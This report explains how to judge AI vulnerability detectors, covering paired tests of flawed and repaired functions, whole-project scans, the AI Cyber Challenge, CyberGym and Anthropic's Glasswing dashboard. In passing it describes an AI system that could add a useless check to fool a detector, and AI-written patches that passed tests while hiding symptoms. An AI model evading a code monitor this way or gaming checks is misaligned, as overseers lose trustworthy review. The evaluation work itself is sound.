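Most surface cues give the detector little help in the paired test, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version come from the same project, have the same style and share nearly all their words. The detector judges each version separately, so there are four possible outcomes for each pair.

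Cichoń and Dmitruk compare detectors with a "null model", an imaginary detector that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability *p*. Because it flags each version of a function independently, it flags only the vulnerable version in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, and only the repaired version equally often.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Null model's share | If *p* = 0.8 | If *p* = 1 |
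|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | *p*(1 − *p*) | 16% | 0% |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | *p*² | 64% | 100% |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − *p*)² | 4% | 0% |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | *p*(1 − *p*) | 16% | 0% |

The null model's F1 is easy to calculate. Over *n* pairs, it makes *np* correct flags and *np* false alarms, and misses *n*(1 − *p*) vulnerable functions. F1 is twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus the false alarms and the misses, which simplifies to

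F1 = 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*)

With *p* = 0.8, F1 is 0.62. With *p* = 1, the detector flags everything and gets no pairs right, but F1 rises to 0.67. So a detector that ignores the code can improve its F1 just by flagging more often.

The share of correct pairs is not enough by itself. Under the null model, a coin toss (*p* = 0.5) gets 25% of pairs right, more than most real models do, but it also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed share from the correct share to get a net score. This score is zero for the null model at every value of *p*, so a detector that scores clearly above zero must be responding to the repair in some way.

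### What happened to 68 models

Five of Cichoń and Dmitruk's six sets of pairs, including PrimeVul, came from earlier research. They built the sixth by pooling pairs from several sources, and used 1,000 of those pairs to test their seven main models and 61 smaller open ones. The table shows the results for the seven main models.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
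|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |

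GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 but got only 11.1% of pairs right. It found 93% of the vulnerable functions because it flagged nearly everything, including 84% of the repaired ones. Qwen3-Coder had the lowest F1 but got almost as many pairs right. Across all 42 combinations of model and test set, F1 closely tracked the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between F1 and the share of pairs a model got right was 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

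GPT-5.2 does better than guessing, however. Flagging code at random at the same rate would get about 10% of pairs right, nearly the same as GPT-5.2, but would also reverse about 10%, while GPT-5.2 reversed only 1.9%. It rarely gave the two versions different verdicts, but when it did, it was usually right. Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got more pairs right than Opus but reversed six times as many, so its net score is lower.

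The 61 open models got between 0% and 27% of pairs right. Only 15 had a net score above 5 points, and the best, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, did about as well as Grok 4.3. Training a model specifically for security work didn't seem to help, since seven security models had net scores between −3 and +4.

Of the 68 models, 64 gave the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. A model's verdict therefore depends mostly on text that the two versions share, and the repair usually doesn't change it. Some of that shared text may be a real reason for suspicion, such as a copy into a small buffer, but it doesn't show whether the copy is safe.

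Details of the method explain little of this. The share of correct pairs typically changed by about 0.1 percentage points when another language model read the verdict from the full answer, instead of it being taken from the required first line. Letting GPT-5.2 write much longer answers added about 2 points, which could be chance. But Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, and the wording may matter more. In *MiST* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B trained on PrimeVul got 5.2% of pairs right with one prompt and 18.2% with another.

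### Results on newer models

In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) ran two published systems, VulTriage and VulAgent, on three newer open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Both systems call the model several times and give it extra information about the code. The systems got between 13% and 26% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right. In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.9% right from the function alone.

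A few published figures are higher. The paper on VulTriage reports 33.8% with GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a 64% result on the same 435 pairs, from a system in which several agents first write down how the code should behave. This is sensible because a missing check is easier to notice when a written rule requires it.

None of these tests includes the leading models of December 2026, which may do better. A buyer should ask for the four outcomes on the exact model the tool uses, since neither the model's size nor its F1 score is a reliable guide.

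### When the repaired version looks more dangerous

Trained classifiers can do worse than guessing when they must tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. Risse and Böhme collected about 13,100 such pairs by matching Devign's vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The six detectors they tested averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary Devign test and 43.4% on the pairs. A detector that gives both functions in a pair the same label scores 50% on that pair, so the share of pairs with both labels wrong must have exceeded the share with both right by about 13 percentage points.

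One explanation is function length. Most repairs add code, as the repair to `save_name` does, so a detector that has learned to associate long functions with vulnerabilities will give the repaired version a higher score. Bian and colleagues found that 475 of 564 repairs in PrimeVul's test set made the function longer. CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in only 42% of all pairs, and in 26% of the pairs where the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%.

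One example from Bian and colleagues is a function from the SerenityOS operating system that reads ZIP files. The vulnerable version does not check the lengths of a file's name and extra data, so it may read past the end of a buffer. The repaired version adds those checks. CodeBERT classified the vulnerable version as safe and the repaired one as vulnerable. When the researchers lengthened the vulnerable version to match the repaired one by adding comments with no words in them, CodeBERT classified it as vulnerable too.

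They repeated this kind of experiment on 133 pairs with four classifiers, using ordinary comments taken from other functions. At first, the classifiers gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 12% to 28% of pairs. When they added enough comments to make the vulnerable version longer than the repaired one, the figure rose to between 59% and 91%. When they added the same comments to both versions, the figure was 20% to 33%, so most of the change came from the difference in length.

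When the two versions were the same length, CodeBERT ranked 83% of pairs correctly, which suggests that it could recognise something in the repair. But this result depended on the padding, as CodeBERT ranked just 28% correctly when the padding was comments made only of hyphens. Length is clearly a cue for these classifiers, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

Bian and colleagues then built a detector, CFVul, to reduce the problem. Three changes matter most:

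1. CFVul reads the whole function in overlapping pieces. CodeBERT reads only about the first 510 tokens, so it may never reach the repair in a long function.
2. During training, CFVul receives a penalty whenever it scores a repaired function above its vulnerable version. It treats both as having the same length when it compares them.
3. In use, it calculates a function's score at 32 fixed lengths and takes the average, instead of using the function's real length.

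CFVul ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly, up from CodeBERT's 41.9%. The improvement seems to come from ignoring length rather than from recognizing repairs better. When the 133 pairs were padded with ordinary comments to match their lengths, CFVul and CodeBERT did about equally well. But at cutoffs chosen on separate data, recall fell from 30% to 21%, with almost no change in precision. A heavier penalty raised the share of correctly ranked pairs to 64.3% but made the detector worse at distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated sound ones of similar length. All of these figures come from single training runs.

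Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, train CodeBERT to classify functions and, at the same time, to represent each vulnerable function differently from its repaired version. They give these pairs more weight than random pairs of vulnerable and sound functions. The detector got 32.6% of pairs from the Linux kernel right, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier model they reran. The null model can get at most 25% right, so PatchCon must be responding to some difference between the versions, though it still fails on about two-thirds of the pairs.

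Including repaired functions in the training data can also make reversal less common. CodeBERT ranked 60% of pairs correctly after training on a version of BigVul that included most of the repaired functions, labelled as sound. It ranked only 48% correctly after Bian and colleagues removed those functions and retrained it. Buyers of a trained classifier should therefore ask whether its training data included repaired versions.

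### Information that the verdict leaves out

A language model may hold information about a flaw without using it in its verdict. As the model processes a function, it computes numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the function's label from these activations, without asking the model for an answer.

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on six open models and measured how often the vulnerable version of a function scored above the repaired one. The models' own verdicts ranked 50% to 57% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. The probes ranked 81% to 82% correctly. Ranking is easier than the paired test because a probe only has to score the vulnerable version higher and doesn't need a cutoff that works for every function.

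The probes may also rely on a surface cue. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of these pairs, so always picking the shorter version as the flawed one would have beaten them. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the probes still ranked about 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. But on 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, they ranked only about 55% correctly. They seem to detect the kind of code that repairs usually add, which is useful but doesn't establish that a function is safe. Cichoń and Dmitruk also did not test whether the models themselves use this information.

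REVA is a detector built on this idea. It gives a language model the function, a description of the project's likely attackers and inputs, a static analyser's warnings, and some of the surrounding code. The model processes this input once without generating text. A small probe, trained on PrimeVul's labelled functions and pairs, then converts the model's activations into a risk score.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA was 60.0% accurate on PrimeVul's test pairs. It got both versions right in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. VulTriage, using the same model, got both right in 26.0% and reversed 7.6%, but it took about six minutes per function, compared with about a second for REVA. When the same models were given the same information and asked for a direct yes or no, they were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than REVA.

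Removing the extra information about the project lowered accuracy by only one or two points on separate validation data, which could be chance. Accuracy also held up fairly well on projects outside the probe's training data. But Lbath and Amini did not compare functions of equal length or look separately at repairs that remove code, so the probe may depend partly on the cue that Cichoń and Dmitruk found.

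REVA is also far from accurate enough to decide which code gets merged. It found about 60% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 40% of the repaired ones. If it flagged ordinary sound functions just as often, a flag would raise the chance that a function is vulnerable from 1% to only about 1.5%. REVA might help choose which functions a slower tool should examine first. It requires access to the model's activations, which the usual commercial interfaces don't provide, so most buyers could use it only with an open model.

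### What a low paired score proves

A net score near zero shows that the detector's verdicts do not depend on whether the flaw is fixed. Such a detector can't confirm that a repair worked. As a merge gate, it would either block the repaired `save_name` along with the original or let both through.

A detector that flags both versions of `save_name` fails the paired test, but it could still be a useful search aid. If it cleared most of the other functions in the project, it would lead an expert to the right place.

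Wrong labels can't account for all of the low scores. Half of the 1,000 pooled pairs come from vulnerabilities that researchers had reproduced by running the code. GPT-5.2 got 111 pairs right in total, so even if all of them were in the reproduced half, it would have got only 22% of that half right. Some repaired functions may contain a second, unknown flaw, and the test would count a correct flag on these as an error. But such flaws would have to be very common to explain why GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of the repaired functions.

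Missing context is a more serious objection, since a single function almost never contains enough code to determine whether it is vulnerable. Nobody has measured how many of these pairs a human expert would get right from the function alone, so we don't know what a good score would be. A model that scores low on isolated functions might also still succeed as an agent that can look up the callers.

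A detector could score well by treating any added check as a sign of safety, because most repairs add one. Bian and colleagues note that they did not test changes that look like repairs but leave the flaw in place. An overseer should test such changes, because an author who wanted to hide a flaw, or an AI system that had learned what code the detector labels safe, could add a useless check.

### Testing five versions of the same function

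A company can test for these cues with vulnerabilities that it has already repaired. For each one, it makes five versions of the code and gives the detector each version separately, with the rest of the project if the tool normally reads it. For `save_name`, they might be:

| Version | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Flag | The detector misses the flaw |
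| The original with new names and reordered parameters | Flag | It relies on wording or layout |
| The original with harmless comments, as long as the repaired version | Flag | It relies on length |
| The original with a useless check, `if (len > 4096) return -1;` | Flag | It treats any check as a repair |
| The repaired version | Clear | It ignores the repair, or has found another flaw |

The useless check still lets a 400-byte name overflow the 32-byte buffer. If the parameters change order, the callers have to change to match, and the company should confirm that each altered program behaves as before.

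The results should include the number of functions for which all five verdicts are correct, and how often each of the four outcomes occurs for the original and repaired versions. Fifty vulnerabilities are enough to reveal a serious problem, but a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Someone should also read the detector's explanations for a sample of the repaired functions it flags, in case it has found a real flaw the company missed.

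## Measure the detector on whole projects

A detector that scans a whole project has to choose what to read. Given only `save_name`, it either detects the missing length check or doesn't. In a project with two million lines, it may never open the file that contains the function, and a report with no findings doesn't show whether it did. A scan also produces a list of warnings instead of one verdict, so evaluators usually need one test for the known flaws it finds and another for its false alarms.

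Li and colleagues ran both tests on 11 tools: five specialised detectors built around a language model, the general agents Codex and Claude Code, and four conventional static analysers. RepoAudit, KNighter and IRIS are three of the specialised detectors. The other two, LLMDFA and INFERROI, work on Java. LLMDFA uses a language model to identify sources and sinks and trace the data between them. INFERROI looks for files and other resources that a program opens and never closes.

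### How many known flaws each tool found

The recall test used 265 public vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java, from eight CWE categories. These include memory leaks, use after free, and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. Li and colleagues ran each tool only on the categories it supports, and counted a flaw as found if the tool reported the faulty code locations. In the table, the specialised detectors use GPT-5.4, the same model as Codex.

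| Tool | Type | C and C++ flaws found | Java flaws found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | General agent | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) |
| Codex | General agent | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| IRIS | Specialised | – | 33 of 105 (31%) |
| LLMDFA | Specialised | – | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 2 of 110 (2%) | – |
| KNighter | Specialised | 0 of 110 | – |
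| SpotBugs | Conventional | – | 23 of 155 (15%) |
| CodeQL | Conventional | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) |
| Semgrep | Conventional | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Conventional | 0 of 110 | – |

Across both languages, Claude Code found 72% of the flaws and Codex found 62%, far more than any conventional analyser. However, each missed at least 60% of the use-after-free flaws.

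A buyer can't judge a tool by the model inside it. RepoAudit and Codex ran on the same model, yet RepoAudit found 2 of the C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. A newer model can also lower recall. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, the tool gave 443 warnings instead of 801, but it also found fewer of the known flaws, 33 instead of 43.

Many of the misses happened because the tool didn't recognise a project's own functions. In one C file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserves memory with `nlmsg_new` and returns early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code both searched for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one, so both missed the leak.

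Li and colleagues then gave four tools a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and repeated the memory-leak test. Recall rose from 80% to 96% for Claude Code, from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 6% to 56% for CodeQL, and from 0% to 48% for RepoAudit. A company that knows its own code could write such a list, which may help more than switching tools.

Recall will probably be lower in daily use. The flaws were public, so the models' training data may have included them, and the agents' prompts named the category of flaw to look for. Li and colleagues also ran each language-model tool only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

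### False alarms on working projects

To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects, looking for one category of flaw in each. They examined up to 300 warnings from each scan, and 5,896 of the 6,442 they examined (92%) were false. A few noisy tools produced most of the false warnings, so the rates for individual tools are more useful than the overall rate.

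| Tool | C and C++ warnings | Share false | Java warnings | Share false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
| IRIS | – | – | 268 | 79% |
| INFERROI | – | – | 1,068 | 96% |
| LLMDFA | – | – | 10 | 100% |
| RepoAudit | 453 | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter | 270 | 96% | – | – |
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 1,008 | 86% |
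| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 86% | – | – |
| Semgrep | 40 | 100% | 329 | 93% |

Codex did best by a wide margin, but Li and colleagues also used it to judge the results. They gave it every sampled warning, along with the project's code, and asked whether the flaw was real. People then checked 621 of its judgements and agreed with 94% of them.

That is good agreement, but it covers all the tools together, and a model that wrongly reports a flaw may make the same mistake when it reviews the report. People checked up to five "real" and five "false" judgements per tool in each project, which should have included most of Codex's 44 warnings, so that risk is moderate. The small sample is a bigger problem, because two false alarms in 22 warnings are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 28%, and seven in 22 with about 16% to 53%.

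Codex also kept its false alarms low by reporting very little. In the Linux network drivers, which have 3.9 million lines of code, it raised three warnings, all judged real. At roughly ten tokens a line, those drivers come to about 39 million tokens. Codex's largest scan of any project read only 6 million, so it can't have read more than about a sixth of the drivers' code. If it reports no flaws in a project of this size, an overseer still has no evidence that most of the code is safe. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in these projects, so the test can't show what Codex missed.

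### What caused the false alarms

Li and colleagues read 355 warnings themselves to list the causes of false alarms, and Codex then sorted all 5,896 false alarms by cause. People agreed with 88% of the 425 classifications they checked.

The largest group, with 3,734 false alarms, came from misclassified program points, where the tool treated harmless code as a source, a sink or some other dangerous operation. IRIS, for example, labelled Java's `Map.put()` as a sink, although it only stores a value in a lookup table. One such mistake can produce a warning wherever a program uses the function. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734. The total may be somewhat inflated, because many false alarms had several causes and the sorting rules checked for this one first.

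Another 861 false alarms came from analysis that missed relevant context in other functions. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function called `create_cache` can fail and return without releasing memory it has reserved. Claude Code hadn't followed the failure back to the caller, `zs_create_pool`, which handles it by calling a clean-up function that releases the memory.

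In 543 cases, the tool overlooked a key point on the path, such as a check that makes the data safe. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) gives an example from outside the study. A web application saved uploaded files without checking their names. The fix added a call to `allowed_file`, which checks the name first, but CodeQL doesn't recognise it as a safeguard.

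Most of the remaining errors involved paths that the program can't take. The text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A language model analysed two calls to the function as if the first used the Haiku version and the second the Windows version, which can't happen because each build contains only one version.

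A single coding convention can produce thousands of false alarms. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them concerned functions that gpac's developers designed never to return a null pointer. A buyer should group a noisy tool's false alarms by cause before rejecting it, since one extra rule may remove most of them.

### What a scan costs

The table gives average figures for one scan of one project, again with GPT-5.4 in the specialised detectors.

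| Tool | Input tokens | Cost | Time | Highest cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IRIS | 0.3 million | $2.02 | 36 minutes | $5.82 |
| KNighter | 0.2 million | $2.36 | 1.7 hours | $6.09 |
| Codex | 2.0 million | $5.38 | 15 minutes | $16.20 |
| Claude Code | 3.0 million | $9.67 | 13 minutes | $45.48 |
| INFERROI | 1.2 million | $12.99 | 44 minutes | $30.82 |
| LLMDFA | 16.3 million | $58.29 | 25 hours | $110.41 |
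| RepoAudit | 21.1 million | $85.15 | 3.3 hours | $566.48 |

Some scans took much more time or money with older models. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 used 225 million input tokens on one project, at a cost of $1,248, and LLMDFA with GPT-4 took more than three days on another. The conventional analysers cost almost nothing to run and took between one minute and one hour on average.

Paying people to read the warnings costs more than running the agents. Li and colleagues spent over 150 hours on the 355 warnings they read themselves, about 25 minutes each. At that rate, ruling out Claude Code's 103 false alarms would take about 44 hours, while all 24 of its scans cost $232. Ruling out Codex's nine false alarms would take about four hours. The scans were cheap partly because each looked for only one category of flaw and read only part of the code, so searching for every category would cost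 more.

### Reporting only what the tool can reproduce

A tool can rule out many false alarms by running the code. For `save_name`, it would work like this:

1. The tool builds the program with a sanitizer to catch memory errors.
2. It works out how outside data reaches `save_name` and writes an input that contains a 400-byte name.
3. It runs the program on this input, and the sanitizer reports a write past the end of `buf`.
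4. It runs the repaired program on the same input. `save_name` returns −1, and the sanitizer reports nothing.

The last step ties the error to the missing length check. A benchmark uses the developers' fix as the repaired version, but in a live scan no fix exists yet, so the tool has to write one. A tool that works this way can withhold every suspected vulnerability it fails to reproduce. Zhang and Chen used the same method to audit labels.

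DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them invented for the contest so that they could not have been in any model's training data. The teams earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, and more points for repairs.

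According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) put that number at 25.

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, and a buyer would normally have one. Much of that result also didn't require a language model. Zhang and colleagues tried plain fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of 40 in C, but only 4 of 23 in Java). The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in challenges where the system had to find the flaw in a recent code change. That task is close to what a merge gate does, so the result is encouraging for that use.

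Reliability decided much of the contest's ranking. One project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. The winning system failed on every challenge from another project without raising an alert. Such failures only lose points in a contest, but a merge gate that treats a crashed scan as a clean one would let the code through.

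Passing step 4 is weaker evidence when the tool wrote the repair itself. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code repair the planted flaws and found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of rounds, which hid the symptom without fixing the cause. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same doubt about a newer result, in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in the SEC-bench benchmark. Stopping the one trigger supplied with a task doesn't prove that the repair is sound.

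DARPA advertises a cost of about $152 per task in the contest, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful trigger, repair, report assessment or bundle of these as a task. It puts total spending at $359,000, which is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, although the money also paid for the repairs and for seven teams doing the same work.

### Benchmarks that require a working trigger

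CyberGym, the best known of these benchmarks, has 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. An agent passes a task if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, says several companies now report scores above 90%.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent receives. Most published scores are from level 1, where the agent gets the source code and a description of the flaw. Only level 0 gives it the code alone. A level 1 score therefore measures how often an agent can confirm a flaw that somebody has already reported. This is useful for sorting reports, but an overseer needs to know how many unreported flaws the agent would miss, and a level 1 score is little help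 in estimating that.

An input can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a full level 1 run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the tasks. In 89 of its 1,286 passes, the input triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and in 10 more there was not enough evidence to tell. Excluding all 99 lowers the score to 78.8%. One task concerned a flaw in how the HarfBuzz text library reads one kind of font table. The model's input triggered a flaw in the code for another font format, and it passed because the repaired version happened to fix that flaw too.

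A correct trigger might also count as a failure if it crashes both the original and the repaired version. This could happen in 217 tasks, where Ding and Wu judged that the repaired version still contained some or all of the original flaw. A language model made many of these judgements, and Ding and Wu acknowledge that their verdicts on which flaw each input triggered need independent checking.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to an overseer's. It has 920 flaws from 139 projects, with a median size of about 613,000 lines of code, and the agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Agents were good at repairing flaws but still had difficulty finding and triggering them. However, an agent still needs to find only one target flaw to succeed. *CWE-bench* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, and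 it sets 250 tasks on that basis, with no hints about what is wrong.

### What running the code cannot settle

Suppose a web shop has a function that fetches an invoice by its number without checking whose it is. Any customer can read every other customer's invoices by changing the number. The program doesn't crash, and a sanitizer reports nothing. A tool could carry out this attack, but it can't recognise the result as a breach without a rule about who may read what.

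Evaluators can write such rules as tests. *MobileCybench* (2026) has 495 checks for 13 Android apps, each detecting whether an agent has broken a specific security property. The checks don't depend on known flaws, and building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported ones. Across five agents, the trigger rate was 32.8% with the source code and 28.8% without it, far below the usual CyberGym scores. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests for business logic flaws in a similar way, with a repaired version of each application for comparison.

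*MobileCybench* uses 495 checks, all written and reviewed by its own researchers, and the method covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. It can't catch a flaw in the design. If a company decides that a date of birth is enough to reset a password, the program passes every test of that rule and is still easy to break into.

Running the code also can't show that it is safe when the tool fails to trigger a flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, no system triggered either of two flaws planted in curl, a program for transferring data, because the input first had to pass through several steps of encryption or encoding. The organisers also gave the teams 13 reports from static analysers, five of them wrong, and asked which were valid. Teams that relied on triggering flaws could confirm valid reports but had no way to reject the wrong ones. Two teams that used a language model to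 judge the reports got 9 and 10 of the 13 right. The tool also has to build the project and feed it inputs, and the organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects lacked the test programs for this.

A tool that reports only what it can reproduce therefore suits an expert or a busy maintainer, who would otherwise lose time to false alarms. A company that relies on the detector alone to review its code should also ask for the suspected flaws the tool couldn't reproduce, or it will never see a missing permission check.

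### Testing a scanner on the company's own code

A company can run both of Li and colleagues' tests on a smaller scale. To measure recall, it scans the whole project as it stood just before each of several security fixes, without telling the tool which file or vulnerability category to look at. Scanning each version three times will show how much the results vary. To measure false alarms, it scans the current version and has its own engineers judge every warning, or a random sample if there are hundreds. Neither the vendor nor the tool's own model should judge the warnings.

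The tool's log of what it read can help explain its misses. A larger budget or a scan split into smaller parts may help if the tool never opened the file containing the flaw, but more reading won't help if it read the file and still missed the flaw.

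## Read the field record, including what it cannot show

A field record shows what happened when people ran a detector on live software and maintainers had to deal with the results. The largest public one is Anthropic's dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. The search is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to use a new model, Claude Mythos, to find vulnerabilities in important software.

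### From candidate to repair

The latest update gives these counts as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
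| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model has produced and nobody has checked yet. The firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, and judged 94.2% of them valid. Claude Code did far worse on false alarms in Li and colleagues' tests.

But "valid" here includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach or because the project doesn't try to defend against the attack. The 94.2% is therefore closer to the share of findings that are real bugs than to the share that an attacker could use.

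The reviewed findings aren't a random sample either, because Anthropic gives priority to candidates rated critical or high. The firms have examined only 17% of the candidates, so the valid share of the total could range from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are wrong, to 99%, if they are all right. Neither extreme is likely, but the dashboard's data don't narrow the range much.

Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 had not been through this review. Anthropic sent these directly, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that they may contain false positives.

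The rate has also risen in a way that better detection can't fully explain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, so the firms had rejected 432. By November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but total rejections had fallen to 367. Somebody must have reversed some earlier rejections or removed them from the count.

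### VulnCheck's criticism

The best-known critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of his articles. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. In early September, the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Garrity argued that a project with more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones could hardly have a true positive rate of 91.4%, Anthropic's figure at the time.

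The gap has since widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings in the November ledger as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and about 1,654 as duplicates.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "duplicate" and "withdrawn" in a way that answers part of the criticism. A duplicate is a finding of the same bug as another Anthropic finding that stays in the ledger. A withdrawn entry may be a retracted finding, a known issue, or a finding that Anthropic edited and entered again. Neither count measures false alarms. Garrity's November article treats the duplicates as flaws that other people found while Anthropic's reports waited, which doesn't fit the definition. That does happen, though, as in September he identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

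The duplicates are a better argument against the headline number of candidates. They make up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and at that rate, about 8,500 of the 37,966 candidates would be repeats. They have also taken up maintainers' time. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent out nearly 5,000 unverified reports by October. The November total of 3,225 is lower because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, but maintainers had already received many of these.

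A simpler explanation for why the repair counts differ is that they cover different sets of flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck's 217 covers only entries the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a patch.

Even 629 is only 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many are overloaded. The first reason is now weaker, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days earlier are still not public.

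Overloaded maintainers probably explain much of the delay in repairs, because repairs come faster when a software company searches its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's May update. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, checks every finding before reporting it and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The number of patches therefore depends on who receives the reports as well as on the detector. A company scanning its own code should expect a rate nearer to Mozilla's if it has engineers free to do the repairs.

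VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since attackers would also rarely exploit dangerous flaws that maintainers fixed in time.

### How serious the flaws are

Garrity's strongest point is about severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Maintainers must therefore have downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical.

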